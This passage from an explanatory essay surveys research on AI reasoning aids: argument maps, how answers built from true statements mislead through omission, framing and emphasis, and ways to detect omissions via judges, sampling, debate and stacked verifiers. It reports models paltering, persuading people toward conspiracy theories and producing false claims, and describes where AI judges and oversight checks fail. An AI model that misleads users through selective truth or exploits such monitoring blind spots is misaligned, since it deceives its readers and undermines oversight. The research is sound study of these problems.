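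These formulas also treat each supporter as a separate reason. Suppose the map listed "those four trials fairly represent all the trials" as a fifth supporter, and a reader who knew this was false set its score to 0. DF-QuAD would still give the conclusion 0.97. By Twardy's convention, the premise belongs to the same reason as the trial results, so if it is false, the whole reason gives no support. A designer can work around this by writing both premises in one box, but then a reader can't score them separately.

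### Does mapping improve reasoning?

Most of the evidence comes from university courses in which students draw maps. The studies usually report an effect size, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Twardy's class of about 135 students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of a semester and gained about 0.72. Tim van Gelder, who developed the course and its software, had averaged about 0.8 when he taught it. Twardy took over partly to find out whether those results depended on van Gelder's enthusiasm, and his class's similar gain suggests they mostly didn't. But the study had no control group, so Twardy could only compare the class with other courses, which had different teachers, materials and students.

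van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. The average effect was about 0.7, and it was 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. Other researchers had estimated gains of 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from teaching critical thinking by any method. The comparison favours mapping, but it sets one group of studies against quite different ones. Many of the 26 were also unpublished, and van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a large randomised trial.

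Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues studied 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. Another 56 students, many of whom had wanted a place in the seminar but not got one, served as controls. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on a section of the LSAT and the controls by 0.5, an effect size of 0.71. The seminar group started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduced its advantage to 1.5 questions. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay also gave higher marks to 15 seminar students than to 44 students from a lecture course.

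Using the LSAT matters because the California test has known weaknesses, including near-identical questions in its two versions. When students in some earlier mapping studies took both tests, the effect on the LSAT was only a third as large as on the California test. Cullen and colleagues' result is therefore more convincing than most, but they couldn't assign students at random or separate the effect of the maps from that of the rest of the seminar. Students spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and got individual feedback, while the controls had no comparable training in analysing arguments.

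Research since then has not settled the question. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

Even if the courses work as well as they seem to, glancing at a map drawn by an AI aid is different from drawing one. Twardy estimates that mapping a two-paragraph argument properly takes half an hour or more, most of it spent deciding how the claims fit together. If people's reasoning improves because of that effort, a ready-made map may not help much. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, undergraduates did find more errors with ready-made graphs than with plain text, but those graphs showed school maths, where students could check each step themselves.

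### Maps written by language models

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had language models build argument maps and used a formula to reach the verdict. The model first writes one short argument for a claim and one against it, or declines if it can't produce a convincing one. In the larger version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments, which makes up to seven boxes, including the claim. In response to a second prompt, the model estimates how likely each argument is to be valid, and this estimate becomes the argument's base score. The formula, DF-QuAD, combines the base scores into a score for the claim, and the system calls the claim true if that score is above 0.5.

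The paper's opening example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument gets 0.85, the attacking argument gets 0.70, and the claim ends up at 0.75. Those two arguments would have brought the claim only to 0.575 from a neutral start. To reach 0.75, it must have started at about 0.71, so most of the confidence was there before the model wrote either argument.

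The accuracy figures point the same way. Freedman and colleagues tested several models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. These are results for the three-box version, with the claim starting either at 0.5 or at the model's own estimate:

| Claims and model | Direct answer | Map, neutral start | Map, model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 74% | 81% |
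| Multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| Medical exams, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 62% | 71% |
| Medical exams, GPT-4o | 85% | 74% | 83% |

When the arguments alone decided the verdict, accuracy was 4 to 12 percentage points lower than when the model answered directly. Starting from the model's estimate recovered at least most of the loss, but that estimate is a single number given without reasons. Expanding the map to seven boxes made no consistent difference. Models have improved a lot since 2024 and may now write better arguments, though the accuracy gap on the medical claims was about as large for GPT-4o as for its smaller version.

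Freedman and colleagues argue that these maps are faithful explanations because the verdict follows from the boxes and scores by a fixed calculation. That is true of the final calculation, but the map doesn't explain why the model wrote those arguments rather than others, or why it gave one of them a score of 0.85.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the links are right, since a map can reach the correct verdict through an irrelevant argument. In this method, the prompt determines whether a link is labeled as support or attack. If the model responds to a request for an attack with an irrelevant argument, the map still shows an attack, and the only safeguard is the score that the same model then gives it. Links can also be missing, because each box connects to the main claim by exactly one path, so the map can't show that an argument in one branch also undermines something in another.

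### Contesting a node

Such a map is useful mainly because a reader can disagree with one part and see how that affects the verdict. In one example, the model Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false, largely because it had given a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true. With a written answer, a user who objects has to ask the model again and hope that it takes the objection into account.

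Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side can't lower the claim's score, and adding an argument against the claim can't raise it. An attack on an attack counts as an argument on the claim's side. Some changes may have no effect. For example, if one attacker already has a score of 1, *A* is 1 and further attackers make no difference.

The guarantee also holds even when the reader is wrong. In the map with all twelve trials, a reader who is certain about one favourable trial could raise it from 0.5 to 1, which brings *S* to 1 and the conclusion to 0.502. That turns "no" back into "yes", despite eight trials to the contrary. Someone who hopes the supplement works could make this change in good faith. Freedman and colleagues left it to later work to test how people use the maps.

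### Adding the eight missing trials

A well-drawn map makes some faults easy to see. A premise with nothing beneath it has no stated support, and an objection with nothing attacking it is still unanswered. But the map doesn't show whether two of the supporting trials reported on the same patients, in which case the formula would count those patients twice. It also doesn't show whether a branch has been left out.

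The eight trials can go in two places on the migraine map. Attaching them to the conclusion, as in the calculation above, weighs them against the four trials and lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.47. Attaching them to the premise that the four trials are representative shows that the premise is false, so the original reason no longer supports the conclusion and no weighing is needed. The second version describes the mistake better, because the mistake was generalizing from those four trials. A reader would still need a new reason, based on all twelve trials, to decide what the evidence shows.

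Until someone adds the eight missing trials, nothing on the map indicates that they exist. The map shows four items supporting the conclusion and none against it, just as it would if the supplement worked and every trial had found that it did. A second model assigned to argue against the conclusion might find the missing trials, but only if it searched beyond what the first model had retrieved.

If the map includes the unstated premise that the four trials are representative, that premise is the best available clue that other trials may have been left out. Its dashed box has nothing underneath, so a careful reader might ask how anyone knows the premise is true. But the box would also be empty if no other trials had ever been run.

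## How true statements mislead when others are left out

The migraine answer is accurate about every trial it cites, but a short calculation shows how much it can still mislead a careful reader.

### What the missing trials are worth

Suppose a trial of a supplement finds a benefit with probability 0.7 if the supplement works and 0.2 if it doesn't. A reader who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1 that it works. By Bayes' rule, each trial multiplies those odds by the probability of its result if the supplement works, divided by the probability of that result if it doesn't. A positive trial therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and a negative trial multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

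A reader who treats the four positive trials as all the evidence gets odds of

3.5⁴ ≈ 150 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

A reader who has all twelve gets odds of

3.5⁴ × 0.375⁸ ≈ 0.059 to 1, a probability of about 5.5%.

Twelve trials would produce between eight and nine positive results on average if the supplement worked, and between two and three if it didn't. Four positive results is closer to the average for a supplement that doesn't work.

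The right conclusion depends on how many negative trials the aid left out, and the reader sees the same four citations in every case:

| Trials that exist | Negative trials left out | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 99% |
| 6 | 2 | 95% |
| 8 | 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 6 | 29% |
| 12 | 8 | 5.5% |

Leaving out two negative trials barely changes the answer, but leaving out eight reverses it. The exact figures hold only if the trials are independent. If all twelve had used the same unsuitable dose, for example, each extra trial would add less evidence, and both 99% and 5.5% would be too extreme.

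### What a suspicious reader can infer

A reader could try to make up for missing trials by being suspicious of any answer that shows only good news. Two economics papers from 1981, Grossman's *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* and Milgrom's *Good news and bad news*, explain when this works. In the simplest case, a seller knows how good a product is and can either prove it or say nothing, but can't lie.

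Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally common, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay 3, so sellers with quality 4 or 5 do better by showing proof. The silent sellers now average 2, so the seller with quality 3 shows proof as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the seller with quality 2 follows. Only the seller with quality 1 stays silent, so buyers who see no proof correctly assume the quality is 1.

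The same reasoning would keep some readers from being misled by the migraine answer. A reader might know that twelve trials exist, that the aid has read them all, and that it is biased toward answering "yes". That reader can conclude that the other eight trials found no benefit, because the aid would have shown any that did, and can arrive at 5.5% without seeing them.

Most readers of an AI answer are not in that position:

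| What the argument requires | The migraine answer |
|---|---|
| The reader knows what evidence the sender has | The reader doesn't know that twelve trials exist, and the aid may have found only four |
| The reader knows which conclusion the sender favours | The aid might favour "yes", "no" or neither |
| The sender can withhold evidence but not fake it | True if the reader opens the links |
| Showing evidence costs nothing | Long answers take longer to read, so even an honest aid leaves things out |
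| The reader assumes the worst about anything missing | Many people don't |

Readers are misled most when the first requirement isn't met. A reader might know that the aid shows every positive trial and hides every negative one, but think that any total number of trials from four to twelve is equally likely. After weighing each total by how well it explains four positive results, this reader should put the probability that the supplement works at about 74%. That is less wrong than 99% but still far from 5.5%, even though the reader knows exactly how the aid selects trials.

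When readers don't know how many trials exist, assuming the worst doesn't help, because there is no worst number to assume. Someone who always imagines fifty hidden negative trials will reject every answer, including those from an aid that hid nothing. And if the aid's search missed some trials, the aid never chose whether to report them, so a reader can't infer anything about their results from their absence.

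### Readers are not suspicious enough

People often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable, even when they could. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. Senders withheld information partly because they expected this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average.

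A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Feedback seems to be one way to teach this, and it also matters for AI advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In one, students discussed five questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, and the fifth answer was always wrong. When students had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded 67% of them on the fifth question if it had been right four times and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

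The feedback in that experiment was immediate and unambiguous. Users of a reasoning aid rarely get such feedback about omissions, because they usually have to find the eight missing trials to learn that they were left out.

### Omission, framing and emphasis

An answer made up of true statements can mislead in several ways. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, separate omission, which is failing to provide relevant true information, from what they call pragmatic distortion, in which technically true statements mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. Framing and emphasis are worth separating as well, and the migraine trials can illustrate all three:

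- **Omission.** The aid reports four trials and leaves out eight.
- **Framing.** The aid reports all twelve but writes that "a third of trials have already confirmed a benefit" when it could have written that two thirds found none.
- **Emphasis.** The aid reports all twelve, with the four favourable trials in the opening paragraph and the other eight in the last line.

A reader with a complete list of the trials can detect an omission by counting the trials reported. Counting won't reveal misleading framing or emphasis, because these can occur even when no trial is left out.

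Developers seldom test whether true statements mislead. Shi and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks for misleading output. All 50 tested for fabrication, nine tested for omission, and three touched on pragmatic distortion, but none of the three focused on it. A test for omission is harder to build than one for fabrication because somebody has to decide what the answer should have included.

### Emphasis on a search page

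The clearest test of emphasis is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,004 American adults saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from those twelve results with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore added no information, and the results it left out were on the same page.

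The summaries changed people's attitudes anyway. On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of the benefits were 0.38 points more favourable than people who saw no summary, and people who saw a summary of the harms were 0.40 points less favourable. The two groups with summaries were about 0.77 points apart. This comparison is more informative because only the slant of the summary differed between them. Summaries of harms also shifted what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

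Participants could not click on the results and had not chosen to search for the topic, so they may have read less carefully than someone with a real question. Some of the pages also contained factual errors, which the researchers corrected afterwards. Even so, the result is a warning to designers that many readers may take their view from a confident "yes" even when the aid lists all twelve trials beneath it.

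### Accurate history with a slant

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied accurate summaries that differed in several ways at once. They asked 1,912 Americans to read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote a default version, one with a liberal slant and one with a conservative slant. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

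| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. The liberal version affected liberal, moderate and conservative readers, while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservative readers.

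The default version is the most relevant to reasoning aids, because nobody had asked GPT-4o to take a side. Its readers differed from Wikipedia's by a tenth of a point, and a reader who checked every sentence would have found nothing to correct. The comparison doesn't show which text was closer to a balanced account, since Wikipedia's editors also choose what to include. It also doesn't show whether the effect came from the facts GPT-4o selected, its wording or the order of the facts. The comparison covered only two events and one model, which is now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other topics.

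### Selecting facts compared with lying

*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) found that lies had a large effect on people's feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of factual statements selected from mainstream media accounts, even though a liar can invent whatever would be most convincing. The study used positive and negative articles that language models wrote with selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications.

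This experiment isolates the added effect of lying, which seems to be small. It doesn't separate omission from framing, because a positive article both picks favourable facts and presents them favourably. In *Truth Wins*, a preprint covering four experiments with people and language models, true messages persuaded people more than false ones, which is broadly consistent with this result. But the creators of the true messages meant them to be true, so the experiments don't show what happens when someone uses the truth to mislead.

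Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed the theory with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. Three of the four studies used GPT-4o, and in the third of these the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

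| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and left its ability to argue against them about the same. But part of the drop came from the model failing to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where it failed. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's, or between 7 and 8 points. The theories it argued for may also have had more true facts in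 their favour than the others.

Since 5.9% of the claims were still false, this isn't a pure test of selective truth, but with about twelve checkable claims per conversation, that averages fewer than one false claim in each. False claims don't seem to account for most of the persuasion in the other versions either. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, the model with its safeguards removed still raised belief by 10.7 points and the standard model by 11.5. In the fourth study, which used newer models with permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 40.7% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that models persuade more when they make more false claims.

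Costello and colleagues describe the accurate version as paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion the claims support, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

The damage was reversible in the first study, where a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Misleading beliefs based on selected true statements may be harder to undo this way, because there are few false claims to rebut. A correction would have to supply the facts that the model left out.

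None of these experiments isolates the effect of omission. Xu and colleagues kept the omitted material on the page, and the others changed selection, wording and emphasis together. A cleaner test would show two groups the same migraine answer and add one sentence for the second group saying that eight other trials of similar quality found no benefit. The Bayesian calculation would then give a standard for how much that sentence should change people's minds.

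### Persuaders who are free to lie

Persuaders who can lie may rarely rely on selective truth alone. Jones and colleagues analysed 3,563 persuasive conversations from their four experiments, most of them with language models and some with human persuaders. They looked for persuaders who made only technically true statements that would still push someone towards the wrong answer. Misleading statements appeared in 37% of the models' conversations, but nearly always alongside false ones. Only 51 conversations, or 1.4%, had misleading statements and no false ones.

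This result may overstate how much misleading advice we could catch by checking for false claims. The instructions explicitly allowed the models to produce false information, so they had no reason to avoid it. The questions also had definite answers in areas such as physics, probability and logic, where few true facts support a wrong answer. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and no selection of true facts makes a good case for day 5. Models that had to argue for day 5 gave up their position 54% of the time. By contrast, real trials support either answer to the migraine question.

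The count of 51 is also uncertain. Human coders agreed less often about misleading statements than about any other feature of the conversations (a kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some misleading conversations may have gone unnoticed because the statements in them were true.

Models that used misleading statements were more likely to persuade the person, even after the researchers controlled for other tactics such as flattery, but this correlation doesn't prove that the statements caused the persuasion. When arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for the older GPT-4.5. Both models made false statements in almost all of these conversations.

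A reasoning aid that has to cite its sources is closer to the accurate version of GPT-4o in Costello and colleagues' study than to a persuader allowed to lie. An aid trained to pass claim-by-claim checks could stop inventing trials but still choose which real ones to mention.

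## Finding what an answer left out

A reader can check an answer's claim that Trial A found a benefit by looking for it in the trial's report. But checking whether the aid left out a trial requires information from outside the answer, because the answer would read the same if that trial didn't exist.

| Method | How it works | Who must hold the missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the source | Software looks for important facts in the source that the answer lacks | The checker |
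| Exclusion list | The aid reports what it found, what it dropped and why | The aid |
| Sampling the discard pile | Someone reads a random sample of what the aid dropped | The aid, which has to hand over the whole pile |
| Opposing advocate | A second person or model argues for the other answer | The opponent |

### Models notice additions more than gaps

Language models are bad at noticing what is missing from a text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing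 them, the three models they tested found nearly all the insertions in poems and scored at least 86.2% on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer attends to pieces of its input text, and a gap leaves it nothing to attend to. Consistent with this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3% when they put the words "missing line" in each gap. That doesn't help a real checker, who would have to know where the gaps were to mark them. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better on such a mechanical task.

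More realistic omissions were still a problem in 2026. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that compare the transcript of a medical consultation with the note an AI wrote about it. (Fox works at Composo, a company that runs such judges.) They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight simple judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Telling the judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes, both flawed and intact.

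Replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller ones helped. In one version, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether the note contains each one. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt describing the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, so it still missed more than three in five of the notes with an omission. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since the simple judges had to answer without reasoning first and a model from a second family did somewhat better.

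It isn't clear whether people share this weakness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to find in reasoning about images. But Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each.

### Comparing the answer with its source

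Two methods from 2026 start from the source instead of the answer. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, alter a fact in the source and measure how much this affects the summary's probability. In one of their examples, a meeting transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. Software changes this to "nearly two thirds", leaves the summary as it was, and has a language model calculate how probable the summary is given each version of the transcript. A summary that mentions three quarters should become less probable. One that mentions only "a large share" should hardly change, which suggests that it left the figure out. The measure is

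dependence = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes. Low dependence is a sign of omission.

The test set had 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with the fact and one without. With up to three alterations per fact, the method was 76% to 83% likely, depending on the model, to rate a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more likely to have left out a fact than a randomly chosen one without it. The best method that only compared texts did so 64% of the time.

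But much of the signal came from wording. Rewording a fact without changing its meaning also altered the summary's probability, and in one case replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the order of the two summaries. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such rewording, the figure fell to between 59% and 62%, no better than comparing texts. An aid that reported a trial's result in its own words might therefore seem to have left it out. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, and a reader who knew which trial to ask about would already have found the omission.

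In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) automate that choice for summaries of hospital stays. They trained a model on records of 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes doctors would cover in their own summaries. For a new patient, the model ranks all the sentences in the notes, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the top 100. Doctors then see the sentences that the summary doesn't cover.

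Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 when a language model judged importance instead. The averages confirmed by both doctors were lower, at 2.84 and 0.68 respectively. The doctors would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission to find every omission, so nobody knows how many OmitEHR missed.

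In principle, OmitEHR depends less on wording, because its instructions tell the language model to count a fact as covered even if the summary phrases it differently. But they also let the model count a sentence as covered if the summary makes a related claim without the sentence's value or timing, so a missing dose could go unflagged. And because the model learns importance from past summaries, it will treat anything that doctors habitually leave out as unimportant. A migraine aid trained on reviews that ignored null results would learn to leave them out.

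Both methods can only find facts in the documents they have. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond the news item being checked by comparing it with similar reports from the previous few days. Adding this comparison to existing misinformation detectors improved their F1 by an average of 5.4%. But that score measures how well the detectors spot misinformation, not how many real omissions the comparison finds.

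### Listing what the aid dropped

A systematic review aims to summarise all the research on a question, and the reviewers have to account for what they left out. Under PRISMA 2020, the usual reporting guideline, they publish their search terms, report how many records they found and excluded, and list the studies that seemed to qualify but didn't, explaining why they excluded each one.

An AI aid could do the same. Suppose the search for migraine trials returned 204 records and the aid kept four. Its exclusion list might be:

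| Reason for dropping | Records |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of another record | 61 |
| Not about this supplement and migraine | 87 |
| Not a trial | 44 |
| Weaker evidence | 8 |

The last row gives the reader a claim to check, "These eight trials are weaker." A reader who opens those trials will find that they are about as large and as well run as the four in the answer, so the aid would now have to write something false to hide them.

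But it could do that fairly easily, because it also writes the list. If it had filed the eight trials under "Not a trial", that row would contain 52 records, and few readers would open them all. The list also can't include anything the search missed.

### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers can check such a list without reading everything on it. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection too big to read. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and the lawyers set aside the low-ranked ones. They then read a random sample of this discard pile. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains this method, called an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of the pile that is relevant. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for a widely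 used review program, calls it the "error rate of the discard pile".

The migraine aid's pile holds 200 records, eight of them relevant trials. Suppose a reader picks 60 at random. The chance that one particular trial is among the 140 unread records is 140/200. If it is, the chance that the next trial is also unread is 139/199, and so on. The chance of missing all eight is

(140/200) × (139/199) × … × (133/193) ≈ 0.054,

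so the reader has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance is lower when the pile hides fewer trials:

| Relevant trials in the pile | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 95% |

The sample is most likely to reveal an omission when many trials are missing, which is also when the omission matters most, according to the earlier Bayesian calculation.

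Sampling is much worse at measuring how much is missing. The aid reported only a third of the relevant trials here, even though the elusion rate is just 8/200, or 4%. If the sample turns up two relevant trials, the natural estimate is that the pile contains about seven, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 20. The aid could therefore have reported anywhere from 17% to 67% of the relevant trials. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that people who sell and promote review software have grossly exaggerated the accuracy of such estimates.

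Part of the problem is a habit of using one sample size for everything. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In a pile of 100,000 documents, two percentage points is 2,000 documents, which could be more than the lawyers found.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* says that sampling only the discard pile can also make a review look more complete than it is. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already marked as relevant or irrelevant. For an AI aid, the pile should therefore include the trials the aid read and rejected as well as those it never opened.

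The 95% figure assumes that the pile is complete and that the aid doesn't choose the sample. If the search never found the eight trials, or the aid removed them before handing over the pile, the reader would draw 60 irrelevant records every time. A clean sample would then falsely reassure the reader, unless whoever runs the collection could prove that the search result was complete.

### Finding an opponent

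Someone who wants the answer to be "no" has a good reason to look for the eight missing trials. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) worked out when this kind of rivalry is enough to lead a reader to the right conclusion. A lone sender who can withhold evidence but not fake it reveals everything only to a suitably suspicious and well-informed reader. With competing senders, even a naive reader will reach the right conclusion if, whenever the reader is heading for a wrong one, some sender prefers the right one and has the evidence to establish it. That sender will speak up, so the reader doesn't need to know how much evidence exists or what anyone wants.

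Real readers can't listen to every argument, so it also matters how the debate runs. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein imagine five considerations, each favouring one of two sides, which gives 32 equally likely cases. The right decision is the one most considerations favour, but the listener has time to hear only two. If one advocate picks both arguments, the listener's best rule for when to believe that advocate gives the wrong decision in four cases. If an opponent supplies the second argument, and the listener accepts only certain arguments as replies to the first, the best rule gives the wrong decision in three. An opponent helps even when most of the evidence stays hidden, though not by much in this example.

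Both models assume that the opponent already has the facts, which may not be true of a second AI told to argue for "no".

### Experiments with debate

Most experiments compare a debate with a single adviser who has to defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people argue about a story that the judges couldn't read for themselves. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. Zhang and colleagues noted that a single adviser can obscure evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to point that evidence out.

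In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges in that study agreed more with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. Debates between stronger models, by contrast, helped weaker judges. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. These results suggest that debate helps mainly by bringing out evidence the judge lacks.

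Comparing debate with a single adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time makes debate look better than it should, since few real aids do that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison, in which the single adviser is not forced to defend a false answer, and still finds that debate helps weak judges.

Recent results with human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated it. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in a group that heard from a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the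 groups also had only about 92 and 80 people, too few to be confident about a nine-point gap in final accuracy. The debate group's improvement was not significant on a related question that the debaters had not discussed.

AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, found that models imitating particular kinds of people reached 78.5% with debate, while the people themselves reached 70.1%. But those are final scores, which don't measure how much the judges learned from the debate.

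An opponent can criticise the answer on offer without defending the other one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, including some that people had made misleading on purpose. Evaluators who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws, and larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't mention, so a critique that lists no flaws is weak evidence that a summary is complete. The models could read the whole passage, so a model critiquing the migraine answer in the same way would need all twelve trials.

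## Why a second check adds little when it shares the first one's evidence or blind spots

A reader who doubts the migraine answer might ask a second model to check it. Suppose two models each miss 30% of wrong answers. If their checks are independent when the answer is wrong, a wrong answer that passes the first check still has a 30% chance of passing the second, so 9% of wrong answers (0.3 × 0.3) pass both. But if both models miss the same 30%, every wrong answer that passes the first check also passes the second, so the second check adds nothing.

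The words "given that the answer is wrong" matter because good checkers often agree anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. We therefore have to look at the wrong answers separately to find out whether a second check adds anything.

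### What five checks are worth

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out how far to trust an answer that has passed *k* checks. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right before any checks, and *m* the average chance that a wrong answer passes all *k*. If right answers always pass, Bayes' rule gives the reliability of an answer that has passed:

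*r* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

If every wrong answer had the same 30% chance of passing each check, *m* would be 0.3 multiplied by itself *k* times. In practice, some errors are obvious and others fool almost any checker. Han therefore lets the chance vary from one wrong answer to another, keeping the average at 30%. In his example, two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, and half the answers are right to begin with:

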